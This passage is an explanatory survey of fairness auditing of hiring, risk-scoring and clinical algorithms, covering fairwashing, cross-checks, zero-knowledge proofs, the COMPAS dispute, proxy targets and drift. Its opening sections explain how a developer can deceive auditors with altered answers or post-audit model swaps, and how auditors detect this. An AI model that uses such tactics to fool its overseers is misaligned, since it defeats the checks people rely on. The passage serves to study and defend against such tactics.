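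An auditor who has only the interface that the developer controls can't rule out fairwashing, as Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. In their proof, h is the model that users meet and h′ is the model behind the audit account. The auditor submits a set of applications Q and calculates a fairness measure μ, such as the impact ratio, which must reach a threshold τ, such as 0.8.

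- If μ(h, Q) ≥ τ, the developer passes honestly and has no reason to change anything.
- If μ(h, Q) < τ, the developer can look for other answers with μ(h′, Q) ≥ τ and return those.

The auditor sees only h′(Q), the answers the developer returns to her queries Q. An honest developer with a fair tool could have returned the same answers, so she can't tell whether these were altered. More queries don't help, because the developer can alter those answers too.

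For example, suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.6. If the developer reports 10 of the 70 rejected women as selected, the ratio becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the tool passes. A rejection reported as a selection looks the same as a real selection, which is why the probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance when they were given only final decisions.

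This result depends on four assumptions:

- The developer can tell the auditor's queries from ordinary ones. A dedicated audit account makes this trivial, but it would be much harder if the auditor applied for jobs like anybody else. Biswas and colleagues, for example, assume that a platform can't recognise queries that auditors draw from real cases.
- The developer knows the measure and the threshold. It usually will, because a law has to state what it requires.
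- The auditor knows nothing else about how the tool treats applicants or which answers would be right.
- At least one set of answers would pass. If none did, every developer would fail and the test would be pointless.

The proof shows that passing an audit through a single interface the developer controls isn't evidence that the developer isn't cheating, though it doesn't show that developers often cheat.

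Holding a developer to the answers it gave during an audit may do little to limit later manipulation. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied a milder kind of dishonesty, in which the developer answers truthfully during the audit and may then switch models, provided the new one gives the same answers to the audited queries. They proved that if the developer's type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries protects better than picking them at random. The answers for 1,000 audited applications then place no limit on how the new model treats everyone else. Large modern models are close to being this flexible.

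### Checking against what users receive

The most direct remedy is a second source that the developer doesn't control. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognised the test, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The two-source test that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose applies the same idea to algorithms:

1. The developer sets up the audit interface.
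2. The auditor submits her queries to it.
3. The developer returns either its real model's answers or altered ones.
4. The auditor records the answers and calculates the fairness measure.
5. She collects decisions from the public service, matches each with an answer from the audit interface, and counts the mismatches.
6. She gives two separate verdicts, one on whether the answers were fair and one on whether there were too many mismatches for the developer to be honest.

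If she can match the two sources perfectly, one mismatch is enough to show that they differ. Usually she can't, because the sources record different things. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public application form has only a name. The auditor then has to guess the sex from the name, and some of her guesses will be wrong. Let q be the probability that a pair disagrees even though the developer is honest, and γ the share of answers that a dishonest developer alters. Among n pairs, the number of mismatches follows a binomial distribution:

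honest developer: Binomial(n, q)

dishonest developer: Binomial(n, γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q)

The probability in the second line includes both the altered answers that the matching detects and the unaltered ones that it gets wrong. With 127 pairs and q = 0.058, an honest developer would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and more than 12 only about 3 per cent of the time. If the developer altered 10 per cent of all answers, the average would be about 19, and the auditor would find more than 12 mismatches over 90 per cent of the time. If it altered 5 per cent, she would find more than 12 mismatches only about half the time.

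The researchers tested this by simulating both interfaces with US census records. Their model, which predicted who earned more than $50,000, was badly biased, with an impact ratio of 0.24 for women. To pass the 0.8 threshold, the simulated platform changed 32 per cent of women's unfavourable results. The auditor guessed each person's sex from the last letter of a French first name and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. Cross-checking 127 of her 750 queries gave her a 70 per cent chance of detecting the manipulation.

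The binomial formula would give almost 100 per cent for γ = 0.32. The simulated platform altered only women's results, so it changed a much smaller share of all answers, which probably explains part of the difference. The detection rate ranged from 37 to 80 per cent across four ways of altering the answers. About 340 cross-checks raised the rate to 100 per cent in the main experiment, but left fewer queries for estimating fairness.

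The auditor must also get q from someone other than the developer, such as a statistics office. If the developer could persuade her to expect 20 mismatches from bad matching alone, it could alter many answers without her noticing.

A social network's API and its website can differ without intentional manipulation. Half of the Instagram posts were missing from Meta's research interface, mostly because of a follower threshold that Meta had announced. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that any discrepancy would be a sign of intentional manipulation. An auditor who finds many discrepancies still has to find out what caused them.

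For a social media feed, the second source is easy to find, since anybody can open an account. The test still fails if the platform recognises that account as the auditor's too. For the hiring tool, rejected nurses could send the auditor their applications and results, and she could submit the same applications through the audit account. She would only be checking whether the same application got the same result, so she wouldn't need to guess anyone's sex, and the nurses wouldn't have to be typical of all applicants. She would still need to know which version of the tool scored each nurse, since an ordinary update could also change a result.

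### Test data that the developer hasn't seen

An auditor without access to users' results can test the system on cases whose right answers she already knows. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues study an auditor with a private set of labelled records. She assumes an honest developer's model is reasonably accurate, so she becomes suspicious if the system's answers contain more errors than a good model would make.

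Suppose an auditor has 1,000 past applications, half from men and half from women, and knows which applicants turned out to be good nurses. The tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and it selects 250 men and 150 women. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, the developer has to report 50 rejected women as selected. If 45 of those rejections were correct, the change adds 45 errors and removes 5, so the total rises from 100 to 140. If the auditor knows that good tools make at most 120 errors on such records, she would notice the excess.

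Now suppose the task is harder, the tool is right only 80 per cent of the time, and good tools make up to 250 errors. About 40 of the 50 rejections would be correct, so altering them raises the number of errors from 200 to 230. That is still within the range for good tools, so the audit would not detect the changes.

In experiments, the researchers trained models on photographs of celebrities and on employment records from Minnesota, and measured how large a gap between groups a platform could hide. Without a limit on errors, it could typically hide 10 to 20 percentage points. With a limit and up to 5,000 records, the hidden gap shrank almost to zero for the easy task of recognising a smile, but it didn't disappear for the other tasks, including predicting whether somebody had a job.

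A public dataset would not work, because the developer would know which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible and could return one that also passes as fair. Such a set must exist, because otherwise she would know before the audit that no honest developer could pass. If the labels are secret, the developer has to guess which answers she would find plausible. But it can keep the records she submits and work out the right answers later, so she should probably use new records for the next audit.

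The method can also fail when the labels show no difference between men and women, because making the answers fair needn't make them less accurate, and the auditor then cannot detect the change. In hiring, she may also have no labels for the nurses whom hospitals rejected.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can tie an audit to one particular model without revealing that model. The developer computes a short string, called a commitment, from the model h and a random number r, and publishes it:

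c = Commit(h; r)

Nobody can learn anything about the model from the commitment c, but the developer can't later produce a different model that matches it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that commits to the model an auditor has approved. When the insurer later uses a model to decide a claim, it has to show the customer that the decision came from the model it committed to.

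It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the hiring tool, the statement could be that the committed model gives application x the score y. It could also be that the model's demographic parity gap on the auditor's test set S is at most t:

Commit(h; r) = c and gap(h, S) ≤ t

The auditor knows c, S and t but never sees h or r. To make the proof, the developer's software turns the model's calculation into a very large system of equations and commits to the numbers that solve it. The auditor's software checks the equations at random points that the developer couldn't predict. If any step of the calculation were wrong, the check would almost certainly fail.

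Researchers have built several versions. *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness bound from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, without a specific test set. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to both the training data and the model and proves that one produced the other. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the data and model. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the auditor chooses test texts for a language model and receives a proof of how well the model predicts them. A fairness audit would compare the results for texts about two groups.

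The other recent systems prove what a language model produced. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives timings for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairZK* | 47 million parameters | A fairness bound | 343 seconds |
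| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | Three sizes of GPT-2 | 16 tokens | 104 to 526 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | A score on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | A score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion in use for each token | The most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

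These figures aren't strictly comparable. Those from Liang and colleagues are sums of separately timed parts, run on artificial numbers, so nobody has yet timed a complete audit with their system. But progress has been fast. In 2024, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 15 minutes. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so an auditor could afford proofs for 1,000 long job applications, which would cost about $64 and take one graphics chip 26 hours.

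Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the model's parameters, so Sable suits models that anyone can download better than secret ones. FlashProve, by contrast, hides the parameters. Sable also works only on a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and that version's top-ranked token matched the original's in 86.3 per cent of cases. A proof therefore covers the system that users meet only if the company serves them that version.

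Proving how a developer trained a model takes much more computing time than proving what the model does. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps. For now, a developer of a large language model can prove what the model does but not which data it learned from.

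### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof can still mislead if the developer saw the test data before committing. Luck and colleagues built models that were more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh data from the same population. They also built models with almost no fairness gap on the audit data and close to the largest possible gap elsewhere. The cryptography worked as intended in every case, since the statements about the audit data were true. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, some because their designers had suggested using public datasets.

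The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh data at random, and to make the proof only after that. Suppose a tool may be wrong in at most 10 per cent of cases, and the auditor draws 10,000 records and accepts an error rate of up to 12 per cent in the sample to allow for chance. A tool with a true error rate above 14 per cent then has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The auditor shouldn't reuse the records, because the developer has now seen them.

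This guarantee covers only the population from which she drew the records. If a hospital supplies the records but leaves out nurses who trained abroad, the proof doesn't cover those nurses. For training data, Luck and colleagues suggest that people could digitally sign their own records, so that a developer couldn't invent or duplicate them. Signatures might help with test data too, but they wouldn't reveal whom the hospital had left out.

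An audit of a committed model also doesn't establish that the hospital uses that model. Every score would need a proof that the same committed model produced it, and somebody would have to check the proofs. A rejected nurse is unlikely to do this, but a regulator could check a random sample and treat any score without a valid proof as a violation. As far as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues know, regulation doesn't yet provide for such proofs, and until it does, developers have little reason to pay for them.

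Even with a proof for every score, much of the pipeline would remain unchecked. If the hospital's software misreads five years of ward experience as two, the developer can still prove that the committed model correctly scored the data it received. The proofs would also remain valid if the hospital changed its cut-off. The hospital could commit to its filters and cut-off as well, since they are also software. It can't commit to the recruiter's decisions in this way, so an auditor who wants to know whom the hospital interviewed still needs its records.

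## What a fairness figure can show

An auditor who has tested the right system on enough people might report that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.8, or that it rejects capable women more often than capable men. Such a figure doesn't settle whether the tool is fair, because a system can pass one reasonable test of fairness and be bound to fail another, and it can pass a test only because its developer chose the wrong thing to predict.

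### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over such figures began in May 2016 with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica got two years of scores through a public records request. It matched them to court records by name and date of birth to see who was arrested again within two years, and counted any score above 4 as "higher risk".

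| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| Rated higher-risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Rated low-risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Had a new arrest, among those rated higher-risk (positive predictive value) | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

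A "positive" here is a prediction of a new arrest, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in hiring a false positive gets someone an interview. ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. This property is called predictive parity, and it meant a judge could read the rating the same way for everyone.

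A table in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* shows that 59 per cent of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, against 63 per cent of Black defendants with one. The paper nonetheless argued that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk rating should raise a judge's estimate of the chance of reoffending. The ratio was larger for white defendants (2.23 against 1.61), but the estimate for them starts lower because a smaller share of them had a new arrest.

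### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links all four rows of the table:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The derivation starts with a group of N people.

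1. pN of them will have a new arrest, and the score catches all but a share FNR of these, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct higher-risk ratings.
2. A share PPV of all higher-risk ratings are correct, so for every correct one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives.
3. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

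Suppose the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people will have a new arrest and the score correctly flags 350 of them. It must also wrongly flag 150 of the other 500, or 30 per cent. In the second group, it correctly flags 210 of 300 and wrongly flags 90 of 700, or about 13 per cent. Nobody designed the score to treat the groups differently, but the false positive rates can be made equal only if the PPV or the FNR differs between the groups.

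The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in Broward County was unavoidable. If Black defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, their false positive rate would still have been about 38 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for white defendants. Better prediction would lower both groups' rates. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the rates of 30 and 13 per cent in the example fall to 10 and about 4 per cent, although the higher rate is still more than twice the lower.

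Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that estimate probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group and for equal average scores across groups, both among people who go on to have the outcome and among those who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risks without software faces the same conflict.

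The theorem explains the dispute, but the choice between the measures depends on what the score is for and whom its mistakes hurt. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which higher-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. If the two sentences differ by 12 months, then among defendants who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6, months more than white defendants, even if the score satisfies predictive parity.

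Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, up from 28 per cent. In some cases she would rather give up equal PPV (predictive parity), for example by using a different cut-off for each group. But different cut-offs mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which is legally risky and which many people would call unfair in itself.

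Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a mistake in how the journalists had built their two-year datasets. The sample therefore included too many people with new arrests, which inflates the base rates and the PPVs but can't change the false positive rate, because that is calculated only from people without a new arrest.

### The health-care algorithm

COMPAS failed one fairness test and passed another. The US health-care algorithm that used costs as a stand-in for illness was badly biased even though it passed a sensible test. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied it at a hospital where patients with risk scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically for extra care, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile for it.

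The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had worse access to care and less trust in it.

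Obermeyer and colleagues could discover this because they had a combination of records that auditors rarely get. They had the algorithm's scores, inputs and training target for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, who had reported their own race. They also had insurance claims showing the patients' costs, and diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings as separate evidence of their health. With just the algorithm and the claims, they could have tested only whether the algorithm did what its developer intended.

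The study's most quoted result, the rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers kept swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No real algorithm could make these swaps, because that would require knowing in advance how ill everyone would be. Ragnedda and Ruiu mistakenly present the rise as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When the researchers trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller, though still large.

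| What the new model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group but made much less difference to how well the models predicted. The developer confirmed the bias on its own data for 3.7 million patients. With the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut one measure of the bias by 84 per cent.

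*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the same case to test a method for comparing possible targets, and the test needed only 1,024 patients. This could make such checks easier to run, but somebody still has to think of a better target and collect data on it.

### When the outcome itself is biased

COMPAS has a similar problem, since an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some of the "false positives" in Broward County therefore probably did reoffend. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the error in every figure in the table will differ between groups.

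Giving a model more data can make it worse at predicting crime if it is trained to predict arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, and so is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be caught for any new offence. A model that includes the neighbourhood gets better at predicting arrests and may get worse at predicting crime. An auditor who tests the model against arrests would see only the improvement.

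For the nurses, the stand-in is a manager's rating. If managers mark down part-time staff, an auditor who treats the ratings as the truth will count the tool's rejections of good part-time nurses as correct.

### Groups, cut-offs and people

The result also depends on which groups the auditor compares. The argument about COMPAS was mostly about Black and white defendants, but *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) focused on Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them. Scores also meant different things for men and women. According to ProPublica, 61 per cent of the men COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

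Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide a large gap. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 50 younger men, 10 of 50 older men, 10 of 50 younger women and 40 of 50 older women for interview. The selection rate is 50 per cent for men, women, younger applicants and older applicants, yet a younger man is four times as likely to get an interview as a younger woman. Dividing people by sex and age together reveals this gap, but each further division leaves fewer people in each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the result a "no-power zone", in which there is too little data to show unfairness even if it exists. With 50 people in each group, an auditor can reliably detect only gaps in selection rate of about 28 percentage points or more. If she finds no significant gap for older women from a small minority, that is very weak evidence that the tool treats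 them fairly.

Sometimes the auditor has to guess who belongs to which group. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.78, and she infers sex from first names with 90 per cent accuracy. Her "women" include some men and her "men" some women, so she measures rates of about 0.49 and 0.40 and a ratio of 0.82. The tool now passes the four-fifths rule because of her mistakes. This example assumes the mistakes are random. If she tends to misclassify women with foreign names, for example, the measured ratio could be too high or too low. Recorded data also differ in their source. In Broward County, the sheriff's office recorded each defendant's race, while the hospital asked its patients for theirs.

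Northpointe also objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low. The journalists had taken it from the company's manual, but they repeated the analysis counting only scores of 8 and above as high risk. The false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The difference between the rates fell from 21 percentage points to 11, but their ratio rose from about two to about three, so either side could cite the result in its favour.

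For systems that return scores, Hartmann and colleagues prefer a measure that covers every possible cut-off, such as the AUC. But an audit based on ranking alone would have missed the difference in COMPAS's error rates between Black and white defendants. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with 62.5 per cent of pairs in the right order for white defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants. If the hospital has settled on a cut-off of 0.6, the auditor should therefore test the tool at 0.6.

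People then act on the score, and they may correct its bias or add to it. The doctors in the health-care study corrected only a little of it. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health. The COMPAS figures cover the scores but not what judges did with them, so we can't use them to work out how many people stayed in jail because of a false positive.

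### From a disparity to a cause

Even a precise and well-chosen figure shows only that two groups had different results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that such a figure can't separate unjustified bias from differences that relevant facts explain. Suppose the hospital's tool selects 60 per cent of applicants for intensive care posts and 35 per cent of applicants for general wards, regardless of sex. If men and women apply for the two types of post in different proportions, their overall selection rates will differ.

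| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 36 of 60 | 12 of 20 |
| General wards | 14 of 40 | 28 of 80 |
| All posts | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The impact ratio is 0.8, and the whole gap comes from which posts people applied for. The gap may be harmless, or the hospital may have set a stricter standard for ward posts without a good reason.

Adjusting for other facts can also mislead. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. But if heavier policing gave Black defendants longer records, adjusting for those records removes part of the bias she was looking for. If the adjustment leaves out something relevant, some of the remaining gap may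 not be bias.

To establish a cause, the auditor has to change something and observe the result. She could swap the names on identical CVs, or find the stage of the pipeline where the gap appears. If the developer retrains the tool without the nurses whose blank ratings were counted as poor, and the gap closes, those labels caused it.

Knowing the cause of a group disparity still doesn't explain a particular rejection. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that group measures describe a population and can't explain a single decision. A nurse who wants to know whether she would have got an interview as a man needs someone to rerun her application with her sex changed to male.

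### From a cause to unlawful discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court accepted in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that discrimination doesn't require intent. Computer scientists often equate disparate treatment with using race or sex as an input, which *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes as a simplification. An employer could leave sex out of the model and still choose the other inputs in order to exclude women.

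A disparate-impact case usually starts with selection rates. A practical reason, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), is that error rates in hiring are difficult to estimate. If the gap between groups is large enough, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. For the hospital, the evidence would be a study of whether nurses with higher scores do better work, preferably judged by something other than the ratings used to train the tool.

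Even then the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well with less effect on women. The table of retrained health-care models is this sort of evidence, although it doesn't concern jobs. An applicant can rarely produce such evidence, because she would need the training data and the means to build other models. Courts have also been inconsistent in how much they demand of employers.

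Some of this may change. The Trump administration opposes disparate-impact liability, and the Supreme Court is due to hear a case about it that could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge has refused to dismiss claims of hiring discrimination against Workday, a maker of recruitment software. The judge hasn't found that the software discriminates.

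### One measure or several

Because reasonable measures of fairness conflict, one could ask auditors to report many of them. *Access Denied* (2025) argues that the variety of measures reflects the many sides of fairness, and that using even simple ones pushes people to state their assumptions. With COMPAS, for example, it took error rates to show how often the score wrongly flagged Black defendants, and predictive values to show that a rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants.

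The argument for fixing one measure in advance is that a choice made afterwards is easy to abuse. With ten results to choose from, a developer can advertise the best and a critic can publicise the worst. Chance alone can also produce a bad result. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair tool, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

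Once a measure is chosen, an auditor still needs a standard for judging the result, and the same threshold isn't equally strict in every population. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 45 per cent chance of selection. With 100 men and 100 women, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 by luck about one time in seven, but with 1,000 of each it almost never will. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) proposes standardising the procedure instead of the number. The auditor declares beforehand what a fair outcome would look like, simulates how much results would vary in the population she is auditing if the system were fair, and compares the real result with that range.

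The best compromise is probably to name one main measure before the audit, chosen for the harm that matters most in that use, and to publish the underlying counts so that others can calculate other measures. Because ProPublica published its data and calculations, Chouldechova could use the same defendants to show why ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's had to give conflicting results.

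## How long an audit result holds

An audit figure that was correct when reported can be wrong a year later, even if the auditor chose a sensible fairness measure and tested the right system. The usual reason is drift, a change in the data, the population or the system after deployment that alters how the system performs. Drift can happen without any change to the model.

Suppose the hospital's hiring tool selects 60 per cent of applicants with ward experience and 20 per cent of those without, whatever their sex. At the time of the audit, 75 per cent of the men who apply and 62.5 per cent of the women have experience. The selection rates are:

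men: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

women: 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.45

The impact ratio is 0.90, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The following year the hospital advertises at a nursing college, and many of the new graduates who apply are women, so the share of female applicants with experience falls to 45 per cent. Their selection rate falls to 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the impact ratio falls to 0.76. The tool now fails the rule, although it treats each application exactly as it did before.

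### Why a sound result expires

A change of equipment can have the same effect as a change of applicants. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a new type of scanning machine doubled the share of women whom software that reads breast scans would have called back for more tests.

The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. EuroSCORE estimates a heart patient's risk of dying in hospital after surgery. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, its average estimate for patients in Britain and Ireland was 5.6 per cent in 2001, when 4.1 per cent died. By 2011 the average estimate had risen to 7.6 per cent, although the death rate had fallen to 2.8 per cent. The same article describes models of kidney injury that increasingly overestimated patients' risk over nine years but still ranked patients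 by risk about as well as before. An auditor who checked only the ranking, for example with the AUC, would have missed the overestimation.

People adapt to a system too. Applicants may learn which words raise their scores, and recruiters may stop reading low-scoring applications. In both cases the pipeline's results change while the model stays the same.

Finally, a system's decisions can shape the data later used to train or judge it. If the hospital retrains its tool on the nurses it hired, the training data will leave out those the old version rejected. The Dutch tax authority's system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits had a more direct feedback loop, because it adjusted itself based on its own past cases. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the system flagged people without Dutch nationality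 more often as a result.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

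Epic's figure differed from the researchers' because Epic's test had been easier from the start, not because the model had drifted. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician first acted. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a clinician had stepped in.

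The pandemic provides a better example of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Patient numbers fell by 35 per cent but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But any plan for handling alerts that assumed the old rate was out of date within three weeks.

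Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. However, with the cut-off set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital can't assume another's result applies to it. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, so the poor result from Michigan is still relevant to them, but not to the 95 using the second.

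Hospitals were already acting on the scores during this test, which makes its results harder to interpret. The researchers defined sepsis partly by whether clinicians ordered antibiotics and lab cultures, so an alert that prompted those orders could look correct because of them. This effect was probably small, since the researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the launch. The error can also go the other way. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that clinicians act on predictions to prevent the predicted harm. If they succeed, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

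### Ten years of fairness gaps

Unlike these studies, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed fairness over time, using records from US veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or get pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter on operations from the next ten years, almost 1.6 million in total. They left one copy of each model unchanged and adjusted another whenever its predictions for patients as a whole became less reliable.

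In the unadjusted copies, the gap in accuracy between men and women grew for all three outcomes. Adjustment reversed almost all of this growth for hospital returns, only part of it for deaths, and none of it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Adjusting it helped both groups but did not close the gap.

Fairness measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. The pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men but stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the calibration gap between the two groups while the accuracy gap grew. The adjustments then helped men more and brought the calibration gap back. A hospital could have concluded that fairness was improving or getting worse, depending on which measure it tracked.

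The study was exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without fully correcting for the number of tests, and over 90 per cent of the patients were men. But the study is good evidence that keeping a model accurate overall doesn't keep it equally accurate for everyone.

### Language models that change behind the same name

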